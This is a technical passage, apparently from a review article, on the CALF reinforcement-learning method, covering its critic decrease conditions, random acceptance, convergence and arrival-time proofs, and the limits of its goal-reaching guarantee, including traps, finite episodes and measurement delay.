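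Yaremenko and colleagues add that the agent can carry out any finite sequence of actions without interruption if $\nu$ is small enough and the critic is flexible enough. $C_{\text{low}}$ must also be small enough. For example, if the stored value is 4 and $C_{\text{low}} = 0.1$, the critic's value at $x = 7$ must be at least 4.9, which is above the stored value, so the update fails for every positive $\nu$.

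### State values and random acceptance

The agent-design paper gives a version of CALF whose critic $\hat V^w(s)$ depends only on the state. In terms of cost, the decrease condition becomes

$$\hat V^w(s_t) \le \hat V^{w^\dagger}(s^\dagger) - \nu,$$

with the same upper and lower bounds. The agent tries the critic update first and chooses its action afterwards, so the question of which action to test does not arise. But a critic of this kind can't rank actions without a model. The agent therefore needs a separate actor, which it can train with any standard algorithm.

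This version also includes random acceptance, which lets the learned policy act with probability $P_t$ when the critic update fails. This probability starts below 1, and the agent multiplies it by a factor $\lambda < 1$ at every step. With $P_t = \lambda^t$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, $P_t$ is 37 per cent after 100 steps and below 1 per cent after 500, or five seconds at 100 decisions per second. Even in an endless episode, the expected number of random acceptances is at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda) = 99$.

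Random acceptance is useful early in training, when a poor critic may reject good actions. It leaves the stored value unchanged, so the next critic update must meet the same threshold. In the worked example, if the learned policy had been allowed to act at $x = 5$ and had taken the system to 8, the critic's value would still have had to fall below 2.1. A larger $\lambda$ gives the learned policy more freedom but can delay reaching the goal. Osinenko and colleagues also adjust the starting probability from one episode to the next.

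Malaniya and colleagues list a probabilistic rule among the features that distinguish their 2026 method from the original CALF. The switching rule in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* is indeed deterministic, but the agent-design paper already included random acceptance in 2024.

### Checking the constraints after an ordinary update

Constrained optimisation at every time step is slow and awkward with large neural networks. In the agent-design paper, the agent can therefore update the critic by a standard method such as gradient descent and check the constraints afterwards. If the new weights satisfy the constraints, the agent stores them; otherwise it keeps the old weights and calls the fallback policy. The designer can also add a penalty to the loss for violating the constraints, which steers the weights towards the allowed range, but the check is still necessary because the penalty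 does not guarantee that the constraints are met.

This shortcut doesn't affect the goal-reaching guarantee, which doesn't depend on how the agent finds its weights. However, an ordinary update may miss weights that a constrained search would have found, which can cause more failures and keep the agent under the fallback policy for longer.

Osinenko and colleagues use a related algorithm, SARSA-m, for comparison. It keeps the stored weights and checks the constraints after each update, but it has no fallback policy, so a failed check only prevents the agent from storing the new weights. SARSA-m therefore has no goal-reaching guarantee.

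The agent can also postpone all updates until the end of an episode. The critic then stays the same throughout the episode, so a success means that the system has moved to a state with a lower value. Malaniya and colleagues use a fixed critic in this way for policies that have finished training.

### From a known Lyapunov function to a fallback policy

Earlier versions of the method required more knowledge of the system. Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee*, start from a known control Lyapunov function $L$, which is a function that some available action can always lower. They also use the system's equations to predict the next state $\hat s_{k+1}$. At each step, the agent chooses an action and critic weights together, subject to upper and lower bounds on the critic and three further conditions. Apart from small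 tolerances, these are

$$\hat V^{w}(s_k) \le \hat V^{w_{k-1}}(s_k), \qquad L(\hat s_{k+1}) \le \hat V^{w}(\hat s_{k+1}), \qquad \hat V^{w}(\hat s_{k+1}) - \hat V^{w}(s_k) \le -\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\omega(s_k).$$

Here $\delta$ is the time between decisions and $\omega$ is a rate at which some action can lower $L$. The first condition prevents refitting from raising the critic's value at the current state. The third requires the predicted movement to lower the value under a single set of weights. The 2020 method constrains refitting and movement separately, so it would have rejected the second success in the worked example.

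The second condition ensures that the agent can always satisfy the other two. Because the critic never falls below $L$, the agent can replace the critic with $L$ without raising the critic's value, then take an action known to lower $L$. This requires a critic that can represent $L$ exactly, and it works only outside a small region around the target. The method therefore guarantees that the system ends up near the target, provided the agent makes decisions often enough. In a simulated example, the method's cost was 20 to 40 per cent lower than a standard controller's from most starting points.

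In 2022, Yaremenko and colleagues introduced the name CALF and extended these conditions to systems with bounded random disturbances. Like the 2020 method, their framework is a sample-and-hold scheme, in which the system evolves continuously while the agent holds each action constant until its next decision. The designer can ensure that the critic can represent $L$ by adding $L$ to the output of a neural network, with an adjustable weight on each.

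Yaremenko and colleagues also noted that engineers often have a working controller without knowing a Lyapunov function for it, so they added a variant that dropped $L$ and called the working controller whenever the critic update failed. It compared the new critic at the current state with the old critic at the last successful state, as CALF does. The variant still used the system's equations to choose actions. The 2024 algorithm no longer needed them because it replaced the state-value critic with a Q-function.

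| Version | What the designer supplies | How the agent picks the learned action | What happens when the update fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method and main 2022 algorithms | Lyapunov function, its controller, system equations | Predicts the next state | Suitable weights always exist, except near the target |
| 2022 variant | Fallback policy, system equations | Predicts the next state | Fallback policy acts |
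| 2024, action values | Fallback policy | Minimises the Q-function | Fallback policy acts |
| 2024, state values | Fallback policy | Uses a separate actor | Fallback policy acts, unless random acceptance applies |

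## Why the agent reaches the goal: the proof and the critic's part in it

In *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, Osinenko and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems, if the fallback policy alone brings the distance to the goal set to zero from every starting state, the CALF agent does too. The theorem doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so it covers every training episode, including the first.

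The proof counts how often the learned policy can act. Without random acceptance, every learned action requires a successful critic update, so counting the successful updates is enough.

### Counting the successes

Let $q_0$ be the stored value at the start of an episode and $q_n$ the stored value after $n$ successes. Each success lowers the stored value by at least $\nu$, and a failure leaves it unchanged. The lower size bound keeps it from becoming negative, so

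$$0 \le q_n \le q_0 - n\nu, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad n \le \frac{q_0}{\nu}.$$

With $q_0 = 10$ and $\nu = 0.5$, the stored value is at most 9.5 after one success and at most 0.5 after 19. A twentieth success would require a value of zero, which is possible only at the origin because of the lower bound $C_{\text{low}}\lVert s \rVert^2$. Away from the origin, the agent can therefore have at most 19 successes in an episode of any length.

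After the learned action that follows the last success, the fallback policy chooses every action. The fallback policy reaches the goal from every state, including any bad state the learned policy may have left the system in, so the distance to the goal tends to zero, which completes the proof.

Osinenko and colleagues give the maximum number of successes as $(q_0 - \nu)/\nu$, or zero if that is negative. The formula gives 19 in this example, but it can be too low when $q_0$ is not a multiple of $\nu$. If $q_0 = 10.2$, 20 successes can reduce the stored value to 0.2, but the formula gives 19.4. This error does not affect convergence, which only requires the number to be finite.

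Perkins and Barto used the same arithmetic to reach a stronger conclusion. Their Lyapunov function has to fall by a fixed amount at every step until the system enters the goal set, so the limit on the number of decreases also limits the number of steps to the goal. In CALF, the arithmetic limits only how many times the learned policy can act, and the system may still be far from the goal after the last success.

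With a small threshold, the limit has no practical effect within an episode. On the TurtleBot, the threshold $\nu$ is one millionth and the size bounds allow an initial value of up to 2,000, so the agent could have about two billion successes. At ten decisions per second, that many would take more than six years.

The count also does not determine when the last success occurs, as Malaniya and colleagues point out. A robot might stand at its goal for an hour while the critic update keeps failing. If the update then succeeds, the learned policy can drive the robot away. This is still consistent with convergence, because the fallback policy will bring the robot back.

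### Random systems

Yaremenko and colleagues extend the theorem to random systems, and Osinenko and colleagues add random acceptance in their agent-design paper. If the fallback policy reaches the goal with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ from every starting state, so does the CALF agent.

The limit on successes holds in every run, whatever the disturbances, because it depends only on the critic's values. Random acceptances have no such limit, but their expected number is finite, so the probability of infinitely many is zero. For example, with an acceptance probability of $0.99^t$, the expected number is at most 99, and by Markov's inequality the probability of 9,900 or more acceptances is at most 1 per cent.

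Malaniya and colleagues instead use the Borel–Cantelli lemma. By this lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur. The acceptance probability may therefore depend on the state and follow any schedule, as long as its largest possible value at each step has a finite sum over time. A probability of $1/t$ would shrink too slowly, so the learned policy could act infinitely often, like the parked robot that keeps pulling out.

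With probability 1, then, there is a last learned action. It remains to show that the agent fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For this, Malaniya and colleagues pick a fixed step $k$ and imagine that the fallback policy takes over for good at that step. Whatever state the system is in, it then fails to converge with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In every run with no learned action from step $k$ onwards, the real agent behaves in exactly this way. It follows that

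$$P(\text{no convergence}) \le \varepsilon + P(\text{a learned action at or after step } k).$$

The last term tends to zero as $k$ grows, which leaves $\varepsilon$. The 2024 proofs condition directly on the time of the last learned action. This is riskier because that time depends on later events.

The fallback policy may take over many times in a run, but its failure probabilities do not accumulate, because convergence depends only on how the path ends. For the same reason, the argument works for both the ordinary limit and the limit-point definition in the 2024 papers.

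### How long the agent can take

The count also gives a deadline for coming within a tolerance $h$ of the goal when the system is deterministic and there is no random acceptance. This assumes that the fallback policy, whenever it takes over, brings the system within $h$ of the goal in at most $L$ steps and keeps it there while the policy remains in control.

Now start a clock at the beginning of the episode and reset it to zero after every learned action. Whenever the clock shows $L$ or more, the system is within $h$ of the goal. With at most $N$ successes, the clock starts at most $N + 1$ times, and each start accounts for at most $L$ steps outside the tolerance. In the whole episode, the system therefore spends at most $(N+1)L$ steps outside, so it must first come within the tolerance by step

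$$T = (N+1)\,L.$$

With 19 successes and $L = 50$, this bound is 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten decisions per second. It limits the hitting time but not the settling time, because a late success can still take the system out of the goal again.

The first CALF paper gives $NL$ instead, the number of successes times the length of the longest fallback stretch. This leaves out one stretch, since $N$ learned actions can divide an episode into up to $N + 1$ fallback stretches.

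The error is easiest to see when no update can succeed. Suppose the fallback policy multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, the system starts at $x = 2$, and the tolerance is 0.1. If the stored value is 0.4 and $\nu = 0.5$, the critic would have to become negative for an update to succeed. The fallback policy therefore controls the whole episode and takes 29 steps to bring the state within tolerance. The correct form gives this arrival time, but the product form gives zero steps.

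The product is also too small when one update can succeed. If the stored value starts at 1, the fallback policy might act for 28 steps and bring the system to 0.105, just outside the tolerance. The critic update then succeeds, a learned action moves the system back to 2, and the fallback policy needs another 29 steps. The system reaches the goal at step 58, which is $2L$.

The papers differ on this point. In the table, no random acceptances occur from step $t$ onward, and $t = 0$ in the last two columns.

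| Source | Arrival bound | With $N = 0$ | With $N = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osinenko and colleagues, first CALF paper | $NL$ | 0 | $L$ |
| Osinenko and colleagues, agent-design paper | $t + (N+1)L$ | $L$ | $2L$ |
| Malaniya and colleagues, version of May 2025 | $(\max(1, N) + t)L$ | $L$ | $L$ |
| Malaniya and colleagues, version of November 2026 | $(\max(1, N) + t + 1)L$ | $2L$ | $2L$ |
| Slowest possible arrival | | $L$ | $2L$ |

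The May 2025 version avoids the answer of zero by setting the number of successes to at least one, but it still omits the final stretch. Malaniya and colleagues include that stretch in the November 2026 version, where they now derive the bound from the pigeonhole principle. If $N$ learned actions split $(N+1)L$ steps into at most $N+1$ fallback stretches, at least one stretch has $L$ or more steps.

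With random acceptance, the agent-design paper's bound is much tighter than the 2026 bound. If the acceptance probability is $0.99^t$, the probability of no acceptances from step 1,000 onwards is at least 99.6 per cent. With $N = 19$ and $L = 50$, the agent-design formula then gives 2,000 steps, compared with 51,000 for the 2026 formula. The 2026 figure is larger because its derivation treats each of the first 1,000 steps as a possible learned action that starts a new fallback stretch, although it is enough to start counting at step 1,000.

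### Limiting how far the system strays

These formulas are useful in advance only if the designer knows $L$. For any particular deterministic episode, a suitable $L$ exists because the fallback policy takes over only finitely many times, but its value depends on where the learned policy leaves the system, which nobody knows beforehand. The uniform version of the theorem provides an $L$ that holds for every starting state in a bounded region.

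It needs two further premises. The fallback policy must be a uniform stabiliser, so that a single function $\beta(d, t)$ of class $\mathcal{KL}$ limits the distance after $t$ steps (if the fallback policy may leave the goal set, the bound includes a fixed offset). A single action must also be unable to take the system arbitrarily far from a bounded region. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. A critic update can succeed only where $C_{\text{low}}\lVert s \rVert^2$ is below the initial stored value, which is at most $C_{\text{up}}\lVert s_0 \rVert^2$. Learned actions therefore begin no farther from the origin than $R = \sqrt{C_{\text{up}}/C_{\text{low}}}\,\lVert s_0 \rVert$.
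2. From there, one learned action can take the system at most to some distance $\bar p(R)$.
3. The fallback policy then keeps the distance to the goal below $\beta(\bar p(R), 0)$, and $L$ is the time at which $\beta(\bar p(R), L)$ falls to the tolerance.

In the earlier example, the fallback policy gives $x^+ = 0.9x$, with $C_{\text{low}} = 0.1$, $C_{\text{up}} = 10$ and $\nu = 0.5$. If a learned action moves the state by at most 2 units and the system starts at $x = 2$ with a stored value of 4, learned actions begin at most 5.9 from the target, so the state never gets farther away than 7.9. From there the fallback policy needs 42 steps to come within 0.1 of the target. There are at most seven successes, so the system arrives within $8 \times 42 = 336$ steps.

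Before the critic's weights are initialized, the designer has to allow for a stored value of up to 40. This gives a distance limit of 21.9 and an arrival time limit of 4,160 steps, while the fallback policy alone would need 29 steps.

If the system starts inside the goal set, a learned action can move it out, so the uniform theorem allows additional overshoot in this case. Osinenko and colleagues note that the additional overshoot disappears if $C_{\text{up}}\lVert s \rVert^2 \le \nu$ throughout the goal set, because no update can succeed in an episode that starts there. With the TurtleBot's constants, a goal set that meets this condition can have a radius of at most 0.03 millimetres. For a goal set of practical size, the designer would have to raise $\nu$, lower $C_{\text{up}}$ or switch off the learned policy near the goal.

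Random acceptance also lets the learned policy act where the critic's size bounds are violated. If each learned action doubles the distance, ten random acceptances in a row increase it about a thousandfold. In the agent-design paper, Osinenko and colleagues therefore switch random acceptance off for the rest of the episode once the system is farther out than $R$. They do the same once $C_{\text{low}}\lVert s \rVert^2 \le \nu$, and also reset the stored state to the origin in that case. A critic that satisfies the size bounds is zero at the origin, so no later update can succeed. This lets them bound the settling time as well as the hitting time.

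They state that the overshoot then stays within its bound with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Their proof considers only the path after the last learned action, but overshoot depends on the whole path, so each fallback stretch has its own chance of exceeding the bound. If a run has 20 stretches and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the bound, at least one does so in 64 per cent of runs.

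In the 2026 version, Malaniya and colleagues account for every stretch and require only a bound on the fallback policy's expected distance. Instead of the two size bounds, they assume that the critic is continuous and that the states with critic values at least as high as that of the worst permitted starting state form a bounded region. They allow random acceptance only where the critic's value for the current state is at least as high as its value for the starting state.

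Their bound on the distance is very loose, but their bound on arrival is usable. For example, suppose the learned policy acts only within 10 metres of the goal and never takes the system beyond that range. Suppose also that the expected distance shrinks by 10 per cent per step under the fallback policy, and that there are at most 19 successes and no random acceptances. The system then has at least a 95 per cent chance of coming within 10 centimetres of the goal in 2,020 steps.

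The bound on the expected distance is 210 metres, because it adds the contributions of up to 20 fallback stretches. For an episode of 300 steps, the resulting bound on the probability of straying beyond a given distance is below 1 only for distances over 63 kilometres. If the fallback policy were certain to shrink the distance by 10 per cent at each step, rather than doing so only on average, the corresponding theorem would guarantee that the system stays within 10 metres.

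### What the critic contributes

The convergence proof requires only that the critic's value is bounded below and that it falls by at least $\nu$ before each learned action. The proof does not require the critic's estimates to be accurate, so an untrained network with random weights would give the same asymptotic guarantee.

A simple counter would also work. If the agent starts each episode with 19 tokens, loses one for each learned action, and follows the fallback policy when none are left, it still reaches the goal. It also still comes within the tolerance in at most $(N+1)L$ steps, provided that $L$ covers every state where the fallback policy takes over.

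The proof needs the floor because, without it, the critic's value could keep falling forever and the learned policy could stay in control without ever approaching the goal. But the floor does not have to come from the size bounds. Malaniya and colleagues clip the critic's output at the lowest total cost possible in the task, which is zero if no step has a negative cost.

The theorem requires little of the critic. Yaremenko and colleagues write that even the hyperparameters do not matter for reaching the goal, as long as $\nu$ is positive. The agent-design paper lists as an advantage that even a poorly trained agent reaches the goal. This is useful to users, but it also means that reaching the goal is no evidence that the critic has become a Lyapunov function.

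An experiment by Malaniya and colleagues supports this reading. They froze a trained critic, turned off random acceptance and added random noise to the critic's values, with a standard deviation of up to 200 times $\nu$. On four simulated tasks, the system reached its goal in all 100 runs at every noise level. At the highest level, the average cost rose from 560 to 658 for steering an underwater vehicle and from −23 to 22 for a robot that can collect a treasure on its way. It hardly changed on the pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks. The fallback policy generally acted more often as the noise increased.

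In the first CALF paper, Osinenko and colleagues nevertheless describe the stored value as a multistep Lyapunov function, which may stay level for a while but must be lower after a fixed number of steps. They state that the stored value never rises, and that for every $t$ it is strictly lower at time $t + T^*$ than at time $t$, where $T^*$ is their bound on the arrival time.

The stored value never rises, and it can fall only finitely many times. Each fall is at least $\nu$, so with $\nu = 0.5$, a stored value of 10 can fall at most 19 times while the system is away from the origin. After its last fall it stays constant, and the convergence proof depends on this. The stored value does not have to approach zero as the distance does. In the episode that starts with a stored value of 0.4, it remains 0.4 while the fallback policy takes the system all the way to the target. In the earlier worked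 example, the stored value halved even though the distance doubled.

A weaker statement is true, namely that the stored value must fall at least once every $L$ steps while the system remains outside the tolerance. Otherwise the fallback policy would have acted $L$ times in a row and brought the system within the tolerance. But the number of tokens left on the counter falls in the same way, so this property does not depend on what the critic has learned.

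There is a stronger case that the size bounds are useful, because a plain counter would let the learned policy act at any distance from the goal. But the bounds, too, work without an accurate critic. If the critic is flexible enough and its training finds suitable weights whenever they exist, the decrease condition and the bounds amount to the shrinking distance limit described earlier. A designer could impose such a limit directly by combining the counter with a radius that shrinks each time the agent uses a token.

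An accurate critic can do better than a counter at deciding when the learned policy should act. Suppose the parking robot drives straight to its spot at full speed under both policies, the critic is exact, and $\nu = 0.5$. If we ignore the heading and the bump, each step costs the squared distance to the spot. Beyond about 0.7 metres, a step costs more than 0.5, so every update succeeds and the learned policy stays in control. At 0.3 metres, a step costs 0.09, so the learned policy can act about once every six steps.

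If a learned action takes the robot to a state with a higher remaining cost, the exact critic's value rises and the update fails. The fallback policy then acts until the remaining cost is at least 0.5 below the stored value. The counter would keep allowing learned actions until the tokens ran out, regardless of their effect on the remaining cost. A good critic can therefore lower the cost of the trip and shorten harmful detours, although CALF refits its critic, which can mask a rise that would show up with a fixed critic.

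Osinenko and colleagues also expect the guarantee to help the critic learn, because the agent does not waste episodes failing to reach the goal. This benefit would come from the fallback policy, which ensures that the agent reaches the goal even while the critic is still poor. When Bolychev and colleagues withdraw the fallback policy at the end of training, they need a separate analysis to show that the learned policy still reaches the goal.

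## The assumptions, and where the guarantee stops

Since the guarantee comes mainly from the fallback policy, it can be no better than that policy. The theorems assume that the fallback policy reaches the goal from every state, wherever the learned policy has taken the system. They also make assumptions about the critic, the random acceptances, the agent's measurements and the machine itself. Most of their conclusions are about episodes that never end.

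### Success from every state

In a random environment, the theorems assume that the fallback policy reaches the goal with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ from every state. If the policy is stationary, meaning that its choice of action depends only on the current state, and $\varepsilon$ is below 1, then Lévy's zero–one law implies that it reaches the goal with probability 1. The assumption therefore excludes a stationary controller that fails to park in one run out of 20, even when $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

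To see why, let $h(s)$ be the probability that the system converges to the goal from state $s$ under the fallback policy. Suppose we have watched a run up to step $t$. The first $t$ steps affect the rest of the run only through the state they have led to, so

$$P(\text{convergence} \mid S_0, \dots, S_t) = h(S_t).$$

By Lévy's law, with probability 1, this probability, $h(S_t)$, tends to 1 as $t$ grows if the run converges and to 0 if it does not. Since $h(S_t)$ is never below $1 - \varepsilon$, it cannot tend to 0, so the run converges with probability 1. The argument also works for the limit-point definition in the 2024 papers. If the policy has even a 1 per cent chance of success from every state, it succeeds with probability 1.

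*Martingale Theory for the Average MDP Enjoyer* (Vandenhove, 2025) gives a closely related theorem about reaching a single target state. If a path infinitely often visits states from which the system reaches the target with probability at least some fixed $p > 0$, then it reaches the target with probability 1. So if every state meets this condition with the same $p$, the system reaches the target with probability 1 from any starting state.

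*A Zero-One Law for Markov Chains* (2020) shows that late in a run, with probability near one, the system is in a state from which success is either almost certain or almost impossible. If a parking controller fails in 5 per cent of runs, there must therefore be states from which it has practically no chance, for example because a wheel has jammed or the battery is empty. The robot's position and heading may not show that it is in such a state. Even if the controller succeeds 95 times in 100 from every pose, the assumption fails wherever a wheel has jammed, because the condition of the wheels is also part of the state.

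Malaniya and colleagues suggest algorithmic trading as one application, with positive cumulative profit as the goal and a cautious rule-based strategy as the fallback policy. This application has the same problem, because no strategy can reach that goal once the account has lost all its money.

A designer can't establish the assumption by testing alone. In their agent-design paper, Osinenko and colleagues suggest running the fallback policy from randomly drawn starting states and bounding its failure rate with Hoeffding's inequality. If 1,000 runs all succeed, the failure rate is below 3.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence (an exact calculation gives 0.3 per cent). But this rate is an average over the starting states. If the policy always fails from 0.2 per cent of them, the average barely changes, yet the learned policy may drive the system to those states. The runs are also finite, so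 they test whether the system reaches the goal within a time limit, not whether it converges.

The zero–one argument and the theorems both require a stationary policy. Yaremenko and colleagues allow the fallback policy to depend on time, and they require it to succeed only when it runs from the beginning of an episode. A controller that drives for the first 30 seconds and then switches itself off may succeed with probability 0.95 from every starting state, but if the learned policy uses up those 30 seconds, the controller does nothing when it takes over. A time-dependent fallback policy must therefore succeed with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ from every state at every step. Under that condition, the zero–one argument applies again.

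### A trap on the way

Suppose the fallback policy succeeds only from part of the state space. From state A, it leads to an inescapable trap with probability 0.1 and otherwise to state B, from which it always reaches the goal. A designer who tests the policy from A and B finds that it succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, and might conclude that the theorem holds with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Now suppose the learned policy never enters the trap itself but keeps driving the system from B back to A. Each visit to A carries a new 10 per cent risk, so the probability of reaching the goal after $k$ visits is $0.9^k$, which is 0.59 for five visits and 0.35 for ten. The limit on successful critic updates prevents endless returns, but 19 successful updates still allow 20 visits to A, which lowers the probability of reaching the goal to 12 per cent.

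The example does not contradict the theorem, because the fallback policy has no chance of reaching the goal from the trap state. It shows the danger of reading $\varepsilon$ as the failure rate of a real controller. The number of takeovers, harmless under the theorem's assumptions, then matters a great deal.

A weaker guarantee survives if learned actions never lead directly into the trap and there are no random acceptances. Suppose the fallback policy succeeds with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ from every state outside the trap. Each fallback stretch then ends in the trap with probability at most $\varepsilon$. With at most $N$ learned actions there are at most $N + 1$ stretches, so the agent reaches the goal with probability at least

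$$1 - (N+1)\,\varepsilon.$$

With $N = 19$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 98 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is negative and gives no guarantee. A designer with an imperfect fallback policy therefore has a reason to choose a large decrease threshold, which allows fewer learned actions.

Another option is to restrict the state space. Malaniya and colleagues note that in some environments every possible trajectory stays within a closed and bounded set, so their uniform theorem can be stated for that set alone. The same idea helps with traps, because the agent keeps its guarantee if the fallback policy succeeds from every state in some region and neither policy can take the agent out of that region. Someone has to show that the learned policy cannot do so, and for an untrained network this means checking every action the machine can take.

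Deterministic systems have a similar problem. A controller that balances a pole may work only while the pole leans by a few degrees, and one bad learned action can tip it beyond that. In the first CALF paper, Osinenko and colleagues refer readers to another work for fallback policies that work only locally. The critic's size bounds help somewhat, because learned actions can begin only within a certain distance of the target. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the state never gets farther than 7.9 from the target, so the fallback policy only has to work within that distance. With the TurtleBot's constants, the bounds help little because learned actions can begin as far as 140 metres away.

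### The step that looks into the future

The trap also exposes a gap in the two proofs from 2024. Osinenko and colleagues (in the agent-design paper) and Yaremenko and colleagues both define $\tau$ as the time of the last successful critic update or random acceptance, after which only the fallback policy acts. They then claim that for each possible value of $\tau$, the system converges with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and they average over these values.

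But nobody can tell at time $\tau$ that the learned policy has acted for the last time, because that depends on whether later critic updates succeed, and so on where the fallback policy takes the system. The run may therefore be less likely to reach the goal, given that the learned action at $\tau$ was the last one.

In the trap example, suppose the critic update succeeds whenever the system is in B, up to four times in total, and each success returns the system to A. No update succeeds in the trap. The runs then divide as follows.

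| Returns from B to A | Share of runs | Success among these runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 90% |

If the learned policy stops after one return, that is because the system is in the trap. Overall, 59 per cent of runs succeed, and the figure in the last column is zero in four rows. Under the claim in the 2024 proofs, it would be at least 90 per cent in every row.

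The zero–one argument repairs this step when the fallback policy is stationary and the assumption holds at every state. The fallback policy then succeeds with probability 1 from any state where it takes over. For any fixed step $k$, the runs in which it acts alone from step $k$ onwards and still fails have total probability zero. There are countably many such steps, so all failing runs together have probability zero. Failure therefore also has probability zero among the runs with any particular value of $\tau$. So the 2024 theorems are correct for stationary fallback policies, and the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 rather than $1 - \varepsilon$.

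Malaniya and colleagues' November 2026 proof avoids the problem by fixing a step $k$ in advance instead of conditioning on the last learned action. The proof is sound, but it applies the assumption to the state at step $k$, which depends on the learned policy's earlier actions. In the five-visit example, the system is in the trap at a late step in 41 per cent of runs, and the assumption is false there. The new proof therefore gives no protection against traps. Malaniya and colleagues also define the fallback policy as stationary, so the zero–one argument applies to their theorem too, and either $\varepsilon$ could be zero or the assumption fails somewhere.

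### Episodes that end

The convergence theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, but in practice every episode ends. Suppose that 19 critic updates can succeed and that the fallback policy needs up to 200 steps to reach the goal. The arrival bound is then $20 \times 200 = 4{,}000$ steps, or 6 minutes and 40 seconds at ten decisions per second. An episode in the simulated robot study lasts only 300 steps, or 30 seconds, so this bound doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches the goal before the episode ends.

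Even the TurtleBot's 500-step episodes are too short for the bound to be useful. If we ignore turning time and assume that the fallback controller drives the robot straight through the slow zone, the robot needs about 28.5 seconds, or 285 steps, to get within 20 centimetres of the target. A single learned action raises the bound to $2 \times 285 = 570$ steps, so the theorem would guarantee arrival within an episode only if the learned policy never acted.

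With the TurtleBot's threshold of one millionth, the theorem allows the learned policy to act at all 500 steps without the robot ever parking. Arrival within the time limit is therefore an experimental finding about this robot and these policies, and a failure to arrive would not have contradicted the theorem. Yaremenko and colleagues nevertheless report that CALF reached the goal in every episode "as expected", and in the first CALF paper Osinenko and colleagues partly credit their theorem for the simulated robot's arrivals.

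A designer who needs the robot to arrive by a deadline can reserve the end of the episode for the fallback policy. On the TurtleBot, a learned action can move the robot at most 2.2 centimetres farther from the target, and the fallback controller, which drives at top speed when it is more than 1.1 metres away, makes up that distance in one step. If the learned policy controls the first $m$ steps without any critic test, the fallback controller may need up to $285 + m$ steps afterwards. The total is then at most $285 + 2m$ steps, which is within 500 if $m$ is at most 107, so the learned policy could run unchecked for more than ten seconds. Such a rule would guarantee arrival by the deadline, but it relies on knowing how long the fallback controller takes from every state the robot can reach.

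### A critic with a floor and a fixed threshold

Besides a lower bound on the critic's value, the counting argument needs a threshold $\nu$ that does not shrink towards zero. If the threshold shrinks as the agent improves, the number of successes may have no limit. Suppose the stored value starts at 10, and the required decrease is 0.5 for the first success and halves after each one. The required decreases add up to 1, so the stored value need never fall below 9, however many successes there are. With $C_{\text{low}} = 0.1$ and $C_{\text{up}} = 10$, a value of 9 is acceptable anywhere between 0.95 and 9.5 units from the target, so the learned policy could pass every test while circling the target forever at a distance of 2 units.

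A threshold that depends on the state can cause a subtler failure. In the first CALF paper, Osinenko and colleagues write that a quadratic rate of decrease may replace the constant, although their proof counts successes using the constant. Suppose the critic has to fall by $3\lVert s \rVert^2$, with $C_{\text{low}} = 1$, and the first success occurs at distance 1 with a stored value of 1. The learned action then moves the system to distance 2, and the fallback policy halves the distance at each step. At distance 1 the update fails because the critic would have to become negative. At distance 0.5 it succeeds with a value of exactly 0.25, and the learned policy moves the system back to distance 2.

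The next success comes at distance 0.25, then at 0.125, and so on without end. The system gets closer to the target with each success but returns to distance 2 in between. Zero is a limit point of the distance, as the weaker definition requires, but the distance does not converge. A quadratic rate is safe if the designer combines it with a fixed minimum, because each success then lowers the stored value by at least that minimum.

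A very small threshold can also disappear in rounding. Neural-network software commonly stores numbers with 32 bits, and near 2,000 neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0001 apart. Subtracting one millionth from such a number leaves it unchanged. A critic value this large, which the TurtleBot's bounds allow, would then pass the test without decreasing. Using 64-bit numbers avoids the problem at these values.

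### Random acceptance that fades slowly

The convergence theorem allows any decay factor $\lambda$ below 1 for random acceptance, but a large $\lambda$ can greatly delay arrival. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the expected number of random acceptances over an endless episode is about 1,000. In a 300-step episode, the acceptance probability is still 74 per cent at the end. Even if every critic update failed, the learned policy would choose the action in about 259 of the 300 steps on average. It takes about 9,900 steps, or more than 16 minutes at ten decisions per second, to reach a 95 per cent chance that no random acceptances remain. The arrival bound based on successful updates starts to apply only after this wait.

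Malaniya and colleagues observed the effect on their simulated treasure-collecting robot. With a decay factor of about 0.9992 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the robot was at its goal at the end of only 5 to 17 per cent of trials, depending on how well they had trained the learned policy. With the fallback policy alone, it was there at the end of every trial. They say this doesn't contradict their theorem, which concerns eventual behaviour, because the fallback policy had too few steps left. That is correct, but a user who needs the robot to finish a job in 1,000 steps has to choose $\lambda$ to suit the episode length.

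### Measurements, disturbances and wear

The theorems assume that the agent observes the whole state at each step without delay. The counting argument does not depend on this assumption, because it uses only the critic's values, regardless of which measurements the critic takes as input. But the fallback policy may stop working if observations are partial or delayed.

Suppose a cart moves along a line and its position $x$ changes by $u$ at each step. The controller $u = -x$ brings it to the target at 0 in one step. If measurements arrive one step late, the same controller uses the previous position. A cart that starts at 1 and has no measurement for its first action then cycles through the positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and 0 forever. A controller that corrects only a quarter of the delayed distance does reach the target. The designer can restore the theorem's assumptions by including the previous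 position in the state, but then has to find a fallback policy that works despite the delay.

Controllers with a memory need similar care. In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Malaniya and colleagues named PID control as a way to build the fallback policy. A PID controller reacts to the current error, its rate of change and its accumulated sum. The sum is not part of the machine's physical state, so the controller is stationary only if the designer adds the sum to the state. The designer must also decide what happens to the sum while the learned policy is in control. If the sum keeps growing during a long detour, the PID controller may overshoot badly when it takes over.

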